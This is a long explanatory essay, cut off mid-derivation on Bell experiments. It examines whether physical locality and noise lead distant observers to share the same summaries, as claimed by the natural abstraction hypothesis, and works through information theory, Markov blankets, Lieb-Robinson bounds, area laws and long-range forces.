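# Does local physics give all observers the same summaries? The core argument for natural abstractions

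## What does the argument claim, step by step?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about where concepts come from. According to it, the physical world has certain summaries, called natural abstractions, that a wide range of very different observers will independently come to use. A summary here is any function of a system's detailed state that keeps some information and discards the rest. For example, the temperature of a pan of water leaves out what each molecule is doing. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want from them), has developed the hypothesis since 2020. His central argument for it is that physical influence spreads from neighbour to neighbour and noise on the way destroys most of the detail, so distant observers all receive the same few facts.

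Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) illustrates the idea with a toaster on a kitchen counter. A thermometer some distance away can give a fair estimate of the toaster's temperature. The air there is cooler than the toaster, but an observer who knows how heat spreads through the room can predict the difference and correct for it. Small air currents blur the estimate, and the observer cannot predict them. Only the currents count as noise, which here means variation in a layer that the observer cannot predict from what they know. No thermometer reading, however precise, can show how one particular atom in the heating wire was moving a minute ago. The atom jostled the air molecules next to it, and those jostled others, but by the time its effect crosses the room, it is too mixed up with everything else that happened on the way to be recovered.

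A turning gear shows how much information is lost over distance. A steel gear of 56 grams contains roughly 6 × 10²³ atoms, and it takes three numbers to give the velocity of each. In *Anatomy of a Gear*, Wentworth considers one small patch of the metal. The vibrations of an atom there are correlated with those of its neighbours, but the correlation fades over a short distance, so an observer can learn almost nothing about a distant patch from the vibrations in this one. But the observer can use the patch's average motion to work out the rotation speed of the whole gear, and from that the average motion of every other patch and of the gears that mesh with it. Someone who wants to predict the gearbox can therefore use one number in place of nearly 2 × 10²⁴.

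The gear's speed is not enough to answer every question. Predicting the sound it makes when a hammer hits it requires knowing its vibrations, and predicting whether it will burn a finger requires knowing its temperature. The speed is also not available to every observer. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Wentworth agreed that information about the speed stays with the gear and does not reach a person standing outside the closed box. In this argument, "far away" always means far along some route that the information can travel.

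### The seven steps

Wentworth developed the argument over several years, usually a piece at a time. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), which reviews the programme and formally proves some of its theorems, condenses the early part into a short claim about locality, noise and chaos. The full argument has seven steps.

1. Locality: things interact directly only with what is near them in space and time. So anything that affects a distant object must do it through whatever lies between.
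2. Screening: influence has to pass through every layer in between, with no way round. So a distant observer can learn about the source only what each of those layers carries.
3. Loss: the layers are noisy, and each one blurs what it hands on. So over many layers, any information not passed on almost perfectly disappears.
4. Conservation: what does arrive is carried by quantities that the layers preserve. So a list of those quantities is also a list of what distant observers can find out.
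5. Smallness: the preserved quantities are few compared with the numbers in the full state. So a short summary holds everything about the source that matters far away.
6. Redundancy: since every layer carries the preserved quantities, observers can read them off in many separate places. So observers in different positions have access to the same facts.
7. Convergence: distant observers therefore form the same summaries, and these summaries are their concepts.

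The steps up to Redundancy are about the world. Convergence is also about minds, so it needs a reason why minds would want the facts that carry over long distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise washes out those small effects before they could affect the mouse in any way it could predict. It does need to know the cat's position and direction, and so would a creature with quite different goals. The example is persuasive for the mouse, but a flea living among the hairs would need different information, and the first six steps don't rule out such an observer.

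When Filan asked which agents the hypothesis applies to, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet cover that question. His working answer at the time of the 2023 review was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which includes organisms shaped by evolution and neural networks shaped by training.

### The tools that make the steps precise

Each step has a counterpart in probability theory, and a handful of concepts cover nearly all of it.

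A random variable is a quantity whose value is uncertain, together with a probability for each value it might take. One example is the result of a coin flip. Another is the list of positions and velocities of every atom in one patch of a gear, which has far more possible values.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. It is defined as I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the initial uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains on average once Y is known. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) uses the example of a fair coin and a slip of paper on which somebody writes "H" or "T". Before anyone looks, there is one bit of uncertainty about the coin. A perfectly reliable slip removes all of it, so the mutual information between coin and slip is one bit. If the writer errs one time in ten,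 the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits.

Two variables are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z when this holds once Z is known, or P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die that may be loaded. The rolls are not independent for someone who doesn't know the loading, because a run of sixes makes another six more likely. Once they know exactly how the die is loaded, earlier rolls give no further information about later ones.

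A causal graph shows which variables influence which. Each variable is a point, with an arrow to every variable it affects directly. A path of several arrows represents indirect influence. In such a graph, locality means that arrows run only between neighbouring variables.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of a system, so that the parts are independent once its values are known. *The Telephone Theorem* gives the example of a box that somebody closes and later opens. Between those moments, the inside and outside can affect each other only through the walls. The full blanket consists of the walls, plus the state of the box when it is closed and when it is opened. Screening is the claim that a source can be surrounded by many nested blankets, like shells of air around the toaster. The blankets can also be moments in time. For a sealed container of gas, the complete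 state of the molecules at noon separates everything inside before noon from everything inside after it.

These nested blankets serve as a rough measure of distance. They show that one thing lies beyond another, but not how far, because one can pack them tightly or space them widely. Drawing them outward in different directions can also give different answers. Filan gave Wentworth the example of a house with two directional antennas, one sending out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Two observers at the same distance from the house, one in each beam, learn different things about it. Wentworth accepted this and treated the television episode as an abstraction that belongs to one cone of air, much as the rotation speed belongs to the inside of the gearbox. For Convergence, this means that observers share a summary only if they are where the same information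 arrives.

The last tool is the data processing inequality. Processing a message cannot add information about its source. If X influences Z only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Suppose a second, equally careless clerk copies the slip about the coin without seeing the coin. The new slip holds about 0.32 bits of information about the flip, down from 0.53. The tenth slip in such a chain holds less than a hundredth of a bit.

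The data processing inequality implies that information about the source cannot increase as it passes from layer to layer. It can stay the same, since a chain of clerks who each copy a bit perfectly would deliver the full bit at the far end. To conclude that information is lost, the argument also needs the premise that real layers are noisy. The Telephone Theorem adds that only perfectly preserved information gets through in the limit of infinitely many layers.

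### Where the argument came from, and what it was for

*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) proposed defining abstraction as keeping the information relevant to things far away and throwing out the rest. An astronomer who predicts the path of the sun can treat other stars as points, each with a total mass and a centre. *Public Static* (2020) added the mechanism, noisy variables in between that wipe out fine detail. The theorem followed in August 2021, named after the children's game in which a whispered message decays along a line of players. In early 2022 Wentworth turned to redundant information, meaning information that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. This gave him one summary for a whole system, whereas the theorem had needed a separate one for each way of drawing the blankets. It also covered cases in which distance matters little. For example, an observer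 can learn from any one pencil that pencils are wood around a graphite core. In 2023 he proved a result for finite distances, since real observers are never infinitely far from anything. According to the 2025 update of *The Plan*, his outline of the research programme, most of his effort in 2023 and 2024 went into natural latents. These are hidden variables that explain how the parts of a system are related and that an observer can also recover from the parts. In their 2025 paper, he and David Lorell study when one observer can be sure of translating such variables into another observer's terms.

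Wentworth wanted to find out whether AI systems would share human concepts. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about the quantum state of the matter that makes these up. Getting an AI system to respect human wishes therefore requires connecting those concepts to whatever the system uses internally. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth argued that if the hypothesis is true, a wide variety of learning systems will reliably arrive at approximately the concepts that people use, and researchers could specify those concepts precisely. He hoped eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the natural abstractions in any environment and writes them in a standard form. He would then apply it to the real world and check whether it produced recognisable human concepts.

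Wentworth also wanted to explain how children learn words from so few examples. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all possible million-bit images into "apple" and "not apple". A brute-force learner would need around 2^1,000,000 labelled images to identify the right one, but a baby needs only one or two. Something must narrow the options before the baby hears the word, and Wentworth suggests that natural abstractions do this. A prior that evolution built into human brains alone would explain the baby's learning equally well, but it would give no reason to expect the same concepts in a machine.

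### Three claims under one name

Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis comes from treating it as a single claim. Chan, Lang and Jenner distinguish two claims that they find people sometimes conflate, as well as a more general background claim.

The background claim is that the world can be summarized well at all. An engineer can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and track only voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and track only logical zeros and ones, and still predict what the machine will do. Chan, Lang and Jenner regard some version of this claim as uncontentious. In slides that reuse the title of his 2020 post, Wentworth argues that something like it must often hold for science to work as it does. He calls the claim "abstractability", but defines the word more narrowly to mean that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with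 far fewer dimensions than the system itself. This is roughly Smallness. It is much less obvious than the fact that engineers can work from circuit diagrams, and someone could accept the weaker claim without accepting this one.

Chan, Lang and Jenner use the term "universality hypothesis" for the claim that many cognitive systems learn and use similar summaries. For this to hold, different systems would have to draw on the same small pool of information. The concepts in the pool would have to be roughly distinct, without a continuous range of intermediate cases. A general-purpose learner would also have to be able to pick up any of them when needed, as a person who has never seen snow grasps the concept after one winter's day. The evidence for this claim comes from observing minds, not from the physics of layers. People understand each other's words, but they have very similar brains, so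 their agreement is only weak evidence about minds in general. Comparisons between artificial neural networks provide broader evidence, but the 2023 review found the results mixed. Separately trained networks often develop similar internal features, yet some learn different ones even when they share a design and see the same data in the same order. Two years later, Wentworth and Lorell consider convergence the default outcome "to at least a large extent", and cite newer work in which researchers successfully merged and grafted parts of different networks.

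The redundant information hypothesis proposes a mathematical description of natural abstractions as functions of redundant or conserved information. The steps from Locality to Redundancy support this hypothesis. It could be false while universality is true, for instance if minds agree because similar pressures shaped them. It could also be true without implying universality, as the gear shows. An observer can estimate both the rotation speed ω and the temperature T from any small patch of the metal, and therefore also the product ω^α × T^β for any exponents α and β. There are infinitely many of these products, all as redundant as the speed itself, but mechanics have no words for them. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore claim only that all natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, since many such functions are not natural abstractions. Locality and noise may determine which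 information reaches distant observers, but something else has to explain why those observers would divide it into speed and temperature.

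## How much does locality alone limit what leaves a region?

*The Telephone Theorem* treats the layers of air between the toaster and the thermometer as a direct consequence of the locality of physics. Locality rules out direct action at a distance. It also means that influence travels at a finite speed, which relativity limits to the speed of light. If two events are too far apart for light to get from one to the other in time, observers who move differently will disagree about which came first, and neither event can have affected the other.

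Most influences travel far more slowly than light. Chen, Lucas and Yin (2023) point out in *Speed limits and locality in many-body quantum dynamics* that an orchestra's music reaches its audience at about a millionth of the speed of light. They put the speed limit inside a typical solid at between a thousandth and a hundredth of the speed of light.

Physicists often model a solid as a lattice, a grid of sites that each hold a small quantum system such as a spin, with interactions only between nearby sites. The equations of such a model contain no speed of light and impose no strict speed limit. Sims (2010) explains in *Lieb-Robinson Bounds and Quasi-locality for the Dynamics of Many-Body Quantum Systems* that a disturbance at one site generally has some effect on the whole lattice after any time, however short. But Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved in 1972 that nearly all of the effect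 stays inside a region that expands at a definite speed.

Suppose someone carries out an operation B at one place, and someone else measures a quantity A at a distance d from it after a time t. The commutator A(t)B − BA(t) is zero if the operation makes no difference to the measurement, and its size limits how much difference the operation can make. The Lieb-Robinson bound is

size of the commutator ≤ K × e^(−a(d − vt)),

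where K and a are positive constants and v is the Lieb-Robinson velocity. Until the time d/v the exponent is negative, and each extra step of distance shrinks the possible effect by the same factor. The theorem in this form requires interactions of bounded strength that stop at some range or fall off exponentially, so forces that weaken only as a power of distance need theorems of their own. The velocity depends on the interactions between sites and the geometry of the lattice. It does not depend on what goes on within a single site.

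Chen and colleagues translate the bound into a limit on messages. Alice either flips a spin or leaves it alone, and Bob measures a distant one. Bob's average reading can differ between the two cases by no more than the size of the commutator, so before the time d/v he learns practically nothing about what Alice did. Two distant sites can become correlated in half that time, because a source midway between them can send half of an entangled pair to each. Such correlations, the subject of Bell's theorem, do not carry messages.

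A speed limit determines how soon information about a source can arrive. It puts no cap on how much arrives in the end.

### From locality to a screen

A large grid of cells that all update in step shows how Screening follows from Locality. Each cell's next state depends on its own present state, its neighbours' states and some fresh noise. Suppose a closed shell, two cells thick, surrounds a region, and we record the shell's full history. The probability of any complete history of the grid is a product, with one factor for the starting state and one for each cell at each update. Each update factor involves only a cell and its neighbours, and the shell is too thick for such a group to include both an interior and an exterior cell. Given the shell's history, the update factors therefore split into a part about the interior and a part about the exterior.

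The starting state can still link the two sides. If someone tears a banknote in half and seals one piece in a box, whoever holds the other piece knows the shape of the torn edge inside, even though nothing has passed through the walls since. So the screen, like the blanket around the closed box, has to include the interior's initial state as well as the shell's history.

The thickness of the shell matters because when a cell responds to both sides at once, knowing its state can make the two sides statistically dependent. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, use the textbook example of a burglar alarm that can be set off by either movement in the house or a surge in the power supply. The two causes are unrelated, but someone who knows that the alarm rang and learns that there was no surge will conclude that something moved.

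The state of a shell at a single instant screens off much less than its full history does. Suppose a lamp in a greenhouse flashes once and two cameras photograph it, one inside and one outside. A second later the light has gone and the glass has kept no trace of it. Knowing the exact state of the glass then does not make the cameras independent, because each still holds a picture of the same flash. A full record of the glass over time would include the light passing through it.

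The same distinction matters in a dispute about the free energy principle, a framework that Karl Friston and colleagues developed in theoretical neurobiology. According to the principle, any system with a Markov blanket behaves as if it were inferring the state of its surroundings. A living cell interacts with the outside world only through an interface such as its membrane, and Friston suggested that such an interface naturally forms a Markov blanket. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested this suggestion in the simplest systems with the required parts, using linear equations, random noise and weak coupling. The inside and outside influenced each other only through the interface, but they generally stayed correlated even given the interface's present state, because fluctuations and feedback loops carry correlations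 across it over time. Only a very narrow range of parameters satisfied both the blanket condition and a second condition on how the system's states circulate.

Later work on the principle, such as *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), avoids the problem by applying the blanket to a system's path through time instead of its steady-state distribution. The core argument for natural abstractions also needs a blanket that applies to paths, and locality provides one.

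Bruineberg and colleagues raise a more philosophical objection. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a feature of statistical models that helps a reasoner decide which variables to ignore. Writers on the free energy principle often treat them as real boundaries, such as the edge of an organism or a mind. Bruineberg and colleagues call the first kind a "Pearl blanket" and the second a "Friston blanket". Getting from the first to the second takes premises that the mathematics cannot provide. The core argument relies on one such premise, that the arrows in its causal graph stand for physical influences between neighbouring pieces of matter. Physics supports this premise but does not favour any particular boundary. A shell that cuts through the middle of a cat screens just as well as one that follows its fur, so screening cannot explain why observers treat the cat as one thing.

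### How much a surface can hold

If the outer layer of a region screens it off at a given moment, a short calculation limits what the outside can share with it. Call the region A, its outer layer ∂A and everything outside C. Write I(A; C | ∂A) for the information that A and C still share once ∂A is known. Since ∂A is part of A, the information splits into two terms:

I(A; C) = I(∂A; C) + I(A; C | ∂A).

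Screening makes the last term zero. The first term is at most the entropy H(∂A), because the mutual information between two variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one. So I(A; C) ≤ H(∂A).

A cube of 100 by 100 by 100 cells, each either 0 or 1, can hold 1,000,000 bits. Removing its outer layer leaves a cube with sides of 98 cells, or 941,192 cells, so the layer contains 58,808. However complicated the interior is, the outside can share at most 58,808 bits with the cube, less than 6 per cent of its capacity. This fraction falls as the cube grows. With 100 million cells along each side, about one cell in 17 million is on the surface, but the surface still has about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells.

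These figures assume that the layer screens at a single instant, which the greenhouse shows is not always true. In a changing system, the outside can receive new information from the layer at every update. If the outside has no information about the cube at first, it can receive at most 999,736 bits in 17 updates, but from the 18th update onwards the limit exceeds everything the cube held at the start. In such systems, locality limits how fast information leaves through the surface, but the total can be as large as the volume allows.

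### Where a boundary at one instant is enough

Thermal equilibrium is the main case in which the static bound applies. A system in equilibrium at temperature T has a Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of each configuration is proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is its energy and T is in energy units. If the energy is a sum of local terms, the probability is a product of local factors, so the splitting argument works in space alone, without a history. Wolf, Verstraete and colleagues (2007), in *Area laws in quantum systems*, use this to show that for any classical system with finite-range interactions, the information a region shares with its surroundings is at most |∂A| × log d, where |∂A| is the number of boundary sites and d is the number of states per site. This is called an area law because the limit is proportional to the region's surface rather than its volume.

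Quantum systems in equilibrium also obey an area law, although the classical proof fails for them. Wolf and colleagues start from the fact that a thermal state has the lowest possible free energy, which is average energy minus temperature times entropy. They compare it with an imaginary state in which the region and its surroundings each look the same as before but have no correlation with each other. The imaginary state has more entropy, by exactly the mutual information I. Since its free energy can't be lower, it must have at least T × I more energy. The energy within each part is the same in both states, so all the extra energy has to come from interactions across the boundary. For interactions between pairs of sites, this gives

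I ≤ 2‖h‖ × |∂A| / T,

where ‖h‖ is the strength of the strongest interaction across the boundary and I is in natural units of about 1.44 bits. Heat can therefore reduce the shared information far more than geometry does. If each interaction has a hundredth of the thermal energy, the limit for the cube drops to about 1,700 bits.

The quantum result holds for finite-range interactions in equilibrium above absolute zero. The bound loosens as the temperature falls, and at absolute zero some systems at a critical point exceed the area law by a logarithmic factor. *Area law violation for the mutual information in a nonequilibrium steady state* (2013) describes a system that violates the area law while steady but not in equilibrium. This seriously limits the core argument, because cats and working toasters are not in equilibrium either.

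An area law limits the total shared information without showing that the boundary screens. In quantum systems exact screening can fail when the terms of the energy do not commute, meaning that the order in which they act makes a difference. Chen and Rouzé (2025), in *Quantum Gibbs states are locally Markovian*, proved that an approximate version survives at every temperature above zero. They divide the whole system into a region A, a shield B around it and the remainder C, and bound the information that A and C share given B by a constant times

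|A| × |C| × e^(c × min(|A|, |C|) − r/ξ),

where |A| and |C| count sites, r is the width of the shield, and c and ξ depend on the temperature and on how many other terms each interaction overlaps. That number of overlaps has to stay bounded however large the system is. The proof imagines erasing A and filling it with pure randomness. A process that imitates contact with a heat bath, acting almost entirely on A and its neighbourhood, then restores the original state with a small error. The neighbourhood must therefore contain nearly everything that connects A to places further off.

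The guarantee is weak for large regions. If A is the cube and a larger system surrounds it, the exponent contains c times a million, and the shield has to be wide enough to outweigh that. Yang (2026), in *Improved estimate of local Markovianity for quantum Gibbs states*, presents a proof, found by the AI model GPT-6 Astra Pro, that replaces the volume in the exponent with the size of the boundary. The cube's boundary size is about 60,000, so the shield would still have to be hundreds of times wider than the cube unless the constants are favourable.

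At high temperatures the boundary can be much thinner. In *High-temperature Gibbs states are uniformly Markovian and trivial*, Kim, Yang and Lee (2026) obtained a bound in which the size of the boundary only multiplies the exponential decay. A shield about 11 interaction ranges wide then cancels the factor of 58,808, and each further range cuts the remainder to about a third. The result also covers cases in which the observer sees only part of the surroundings. But the theorem requires extreme heat. For two-state sites that interact in pairs, the thermal energy must be around 100,000 times the total interaction strength at each site. In ordinary solids, chemical bond energies are much larger than the thermal energy, so the argument for a thin screen around a steel gear has to rely on the classical description.

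Even when each layer exactly screens off what lies behind it, a good deal of information can travel a long way. Yang notes that a classical system in equilibrium keeps its Markov property at a phase transition. Yet in the two-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, correlations at the critical temperature fade only as a power of distance. According to *Quantum many-body systems in thermal equilibrium* (2022), a law that holds at all temperatures cannot signal such transitions. For a region in equilibrium, locality makes the limit on information available outside scale with surface area instead of volume, which for the cube still leaves up to 58,808 bits. Local interactions alone do not explain why a chemist needs only three numbers to describe a litre of gas.

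## Do long-range forces or quantum entanglement break the locality premise?

In Newton's law of gravity, every mass pulls instantly on every other, however far apart they are. In quantum mechanics, measurements on two distant particles can agree more often than any shared history could explain. Both seem to contradict Locality, the premise that things interact directly only with what is near them.

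### Fields carry the forces

If Newton's law fully described gravity, a causal graph of the solar system would need an arrow from every mass to every other. A shell around the sun would not screen off the Earth from the sun, because the sun would pull on the Earth directly, whatever the state of the shell.

Modern physics replaces the direct pull with a field, a quantity that has a value at every point of space. In Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, how the field changes at a point depends only on the field, charges and currents immediately around it. A disturbance spreads from each point to the next at the speed of light. Gravity works the same way in general relativity, so if something knocked the sun sideways, the Earth would keep to its old orbit for about eight minutes.

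The argument from the grid of cells to Screening then works as before, as long as the state of each cell includes the field there. The history of the field at the shell accounts for everything the contents do to the outside, whether or not the shell blocks the field. This holds for gravity, which no box can shut out, as well as for electric fields, which a metal box can.

Coulomb's law, which gives the force between charges at rest, looks as direct as Newton's law of gravity. *Local Simulation Algorithms for Coulombic Interactions* recovers it from local ingredients. The energy U of an electric field E is the sum over places of ε₀E²/2, with ε₀ a constant. Gauss's law, div E = ρ/ε₀, relates the field spreading out from each place to the charge density ρ there. Suppose we give each field that obeys Gauss's law a weight of e^(−U/T), with the temperature T in energy units, and add up the weights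 for each arrangement of the charges. The arrangements then have exactly the relative probabilities that Coulomb's law gives. Each factor in the sum involves only one place and its immediate neighbours, so the charges inside a region are independent of those outside, given the field across the boundary.

If we remove the field from the description, every charge again depends on all the others. Maggs's *Dynamics of a Local Algorithm for Simulating Coulomb Interactions* shows how much computation this adds. In a simple simulation of a million charges without a field, moving one charge means recalculating its interaction with the other 999,999. With a field on the links of a grid, the work per move stays the same however many charges there are.

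Locality therefore holds only if the model includes fields as well as matter. Including fields also changes the limits on information, because a field can take a continuous range of values. A cell with two states holds at most one bit, but an exact reading of a field could hold any amount of information, so how much an observer learns from a field depends on how precisely they can measure it.

### Distance weakens detail without any noise

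Wentworth's astronomer treats other stars as points, and the multipole expansion shows how good that approximation is. Take a source made of masses mᵢ, each at a distance rᵢ from its centre. An observer at a larger distance r from the centre feels a pull that derives from the potential

Φ = −(G/r) × Σₗ Σᵢ mᵢ (rᵢ/r)^l Pₗ(cos θᵢ),

where G is the gravitational constant, l runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on, and θᵢ is the angle between the direction of the mass and that of the observer. Pₗ is a standard polynomial whose value here stays between −1 and 1. The term with l = 0 contains only the total mass. The l = 1 term gives the position of the centre of mass, and it vanishes if we measure distances from there. The l = 2 term, the quadrupole, describes how stretched or flattened the source is, and later terms describe finer and finer detail. If the source has radius a, the l-th term is at most (a/r)^l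 times the first.

For example, two equal masses on either side of the centre, each at a distance a from it and in line with the observer, have exactly the potential of a single point with the same total mass, multiplied by 1/(1 − (a/r)²). At a/r = 0.001 this factor is 1.000001, so the quadrupole adds a millionth. For a star the size of the sun, at the distance of the sun's nearest neighbour, a/r is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, and the quadrupole adds at most three parts in 10¹⁶.

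This calculation includes no noise. Empty space transmits every term, so an observer with unlimited precision could recover them all by measuring the field around the source. In practice, the fine detail is lost because it becomes smaller than the instrument's error. If the signal and the error both follow bell curves, a reading provides ½ log₂(1 + s²) bits, where s is the ratio of the signal's typical size to the error's. Suppose the error is a ten-thousandth of the main term and the quadrupole is a millionth of it. Taking each term by itself, the observer gets about 13 bits about the total mass and 0.00007 bits about the quadrupole. An instrument a thousand times as precise would provide 3.3 bits about the quadrupole.

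Precision also determines how many numbers an observer can measure. The l-th term contains 2l + 1 independent numbers, so the terms up to order L contain (L + 1)² in total. An observer who can detect one part in ten million will find nine numbers at a/r = 0.001 and could find up to 576 at a/r = 0.5.

Here Loss occurs because the receiver is too coarse to pick up information that reaches it, whereas in *The Telephone Theorem* noise in the layers destroys the information on its way. Two observers at the same spot can therefore have summaries of different lengths, although the shorter one will be part of the longer one.

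Some details of an object's interior have no effect on the field outside it. Newton proved that a hollow sphere and a solid ball of the same mass pull equally on everything outside them, so no instrument out there, however precise, can tell them apart by their gravity.

The extra weakening applies to static fields but not to light, whose amplitude falls off as 1/r for fine and coarse detail alike. A pair of linked telescopes about 15 metres apart could make out the disc of the same sun-sized star, even though the star's shape changes its gravitational pull by too little to measure. The light also reveals what the star is made of, so an astronomer with a spectrograph has reason to keep much more information than the mass and position needed to calculate orbits.

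### Reading a charge from outside

The total charge of a source survives distance perfectly, because of Gauss's law. Added up over any closed surface, the law states that

total charge inside = ε₀ × (total flow of the electric field out through the surface).

The law holds for a single charge because the field weakens as 1/r² while the area of a sphere centered on it grows as r², so their product is the same for every sphere. If there is no charge between two nested surfaces, all the field that flows in through one flows out through the other. The law therefore holds for a surface of any shape and for any arrangement of charge inside it. Newtonian gravity obeys the same law, with mass in place of charge.

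This is an unusually clear example of Conservation and Redundancy. The field on every shell around the source determines the total charge inside exactly, so different observers can measure it on different shells. The result changes only if charge crosses the shell, because net charge can't be created or destroyed.

But reading the charge this way requires measuring the field over a whole surface. An observer at one point measures only the local field, to which other charges may contribute. They can work out the total charge only if they already know where the source is and that nothing else nearby contributes significantly to the field. The total is often uninformative too. A cat and a toaster are both electrically neutral, so this measurement gives zero for each.

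In matter with mobile charges, opposite charges also gather around any excess charge and cancel its field further out. *Statistical mechanics and dynamics of solvable models with long-range interactions* (Campa, Dauxois and Ruffo, 2009) reviews proofs that in a neutral system at low density and high temperature, the effective interaction between two charges falls as e^(−r/ℓ)/r, where ℓ is the Debye length. At ten Debye lengths, the exponential factor is about 1/22,000. Such a system behaves as if its forces were short-range, even in a model where charges act on each other directly instead of through a field.

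### Systems whose energies do not add up

Mass has only one sign, so nothing cancels gravity. Campa and colleagues classify a force as long-range if its potential energy falls with distance as 1/r^α, where α is no larger than the number of dimensions d. At constant density, the system's total energy grows with its volume V as V^(2 − α/d). For gravity, α is 1 and d is 3, so the energy grows as V^(5/3). Doubling the volume therefore multiplies the energy by about 3.2, compared with 2 for short-range forces. However large the system is, more than a third of the doubled system's energy comes from the attraction between its halves. With short-range forces, only particles near the join interact across it, so the share of the energy from those interactions shrinks towards zero as the system grows.

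A simple model of a magnet shows the same effect without any geometry. Each of N spins points up or down and interacts equally with all the others, with a strength J/N that keeps the energy per spin finite. If every spin in one half points up and every spin in the other half points down, each half has an energy of −JN/4 on its own, but the whole has an energy of zero. The interaction between the halves accounts for the difference of JN/2, which grows in proportion to N.

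Without additivity, some of the familiar summaries of thermodynamics stop working. The usual derivation of the thermal distribution divides a system into a small part and a large remainder and assumes that their energies add up to the total, which isn't true of a star cluster held together by its own gravity. The average kinetic energy K and potential energy U of such a cluster satisfy 2K + U = 0, so its total energy is K + U = −K. If the cluster loses a unit of energy, K rises by a unit, so the stars speed up and the cluster gets hotter. This means the cluster has a negative heat capacity. A system in equilibrium with surroundings at a fixed temperature can never have one, so calculations at fixed energy and at fixed temperature give different answers. Campa and colleagues also describe long-lived states that depend strongly on how the system started and last longer the more particles it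 has. Predicting the system may then require knowing more about its past than predicting a gas would.

The gravitational field on a shell around the cluster still screens off the inside from the outside, so Locality holds in the sense that any influence between them must pass through the shell. But the cluster violates the further assumption that a system's parts are nearly separate because each interacts directly only with its surroundings. The classical area law for systems in equilibrium also fails if the energy includes direct gravitational terms between distant particles, because the probability distribution no longer splits into separate inside and outside factors at the boundary.

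This hardly matters for everyday objects. The gravitational energy holding the 56-gram gear together is around 10⁻¹¹ joules, compared with about 400,000 joules in the bonds between its atoms.

### When power-law forces lose their speed limit

Physicists often leave the field out of their models anyway, since it adjusts almost instantly across a small sample. They let each pair of sites in a lattice interact directly, with a strength that falls as 1/r^α. The Lieb-Robinson bound for short-range interactions does not cover such models. Tran, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *The Lieb-Robinson light cone for power-law interactions*, completed the list of speed limits for exponents greater than d. Up to small corrections, the time needed to send a message over a distance r grows at least as fast as this:

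| Exponent α | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| above 2d + 1 | r |
| between 2d and 2d + 1 | r^(α − 2d) |
| between d and 2d | log r |

In the top row, the distance a signal travels is at most proportional to time, as it is for light. Physicists call this limit a linear light cone. Chen and Lucas proved it for one-dimensional systems in 2019. Kuwahara and Saito extended the proof to any number of dimensions in *Strictly linear light cones in long-range interacting systems of arbitrary dimensions* (2019), and gave an explicit example showing that the limit can fail when α is below 2d + 1. In the middle row, with d = 1 and α = 2.5, sending a message 100 times as far may take only ten times as long.

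Counting pairs gives both thresholds. Two blocks of side L, about L apart, have L^d sites each, so there are L^(2d) pairs between them, each with a strength of about L^(−α). If all the pairs act together, their combined strength is about L^(2d − α), and a signal takes a time of about L^(α − 2d) to cross. When α is below 2d, the combined strength grows with distance. When α is above 2d + 1, sending the signal this way is slower than passing it from neighbour to neighbour, which takes a time proportional to L.

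In three dimensions the thresholds are 6 and 7. The van der Waals attraction between neutral atoms falls as 1/r⁶, the interaction between dipoles as 1/r³ and the Coulomb interaction as 1/r. None of these falls fast enough to guarantee a linear light cone. The van der Waals attraction would in a flat layer, where the upper threshold is 5. Tran and colleagues call power-law interactions "for all practical purposes, entirely local" only when α is large enough. Even then, the effect outside the cone decays as a power of distance, which is slower than the exponential decay in the short-range bound.

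These limits allow for the worst case, in which all the pairs act together. That requires someone to put each block into a delicate joint quantum state, which the atoms of a warm gear don't form on their own. Rubiliani, Shang and Kuwahara (2026), in *Lieb-Robinson Light Cones in Long-Range Bosonic Systems*, found an even faster worst case for bosons, particles that can pile up on one site. Crowding strengthens their interactions, so if nothing limits the initial density, no single speed limit covers every starting state. Even with a limit on density, signals can spread very fast. In a two-dimensional system with α = 4.8 and an interaction that grows with the square of the number of particles on each site, doubling the time can multiply the distance reached by about 76, compared with at most 2.4 for spins with the same α.

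None of this lets a real signal travel faster than light. The models allow faster signals because their interactions act instantly at any distance, and the thresholds mark when a description without the field still behaves locally. Anyone looking for natural abstractions in a particle simulation would have to check that such a description does behave locally, or include the field among the variables.

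### What entangled particles can do

Entanglement is a harder problem, because adding a field does not solve it. In a Bell experiment, a source sends one particle of an entangled pair to Alice and the other to Bob. Each randomly chooses one of two measurements, and each measurement has two possible results. Even a signal traveling at the speed of light could not get from either person's choice to the other's result in time. Call Alice's choice S and Bob's choice T, each 0 or 1, and call their results A and B. They score a point if their results match, unless S and T are both 1, in which case they score if the results differ.

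Locality suggests a simple causal graph for this experiment. Alice's result depends on her own choice and on a common cause λ, which stands for everything relevant in the particles' shared past. Bob's result depends on his choice and on λ. If λ screens off the two sides from each other, then

P(A, B | S, T, λ) = P(A | S, λ) × P(B | T, λ).

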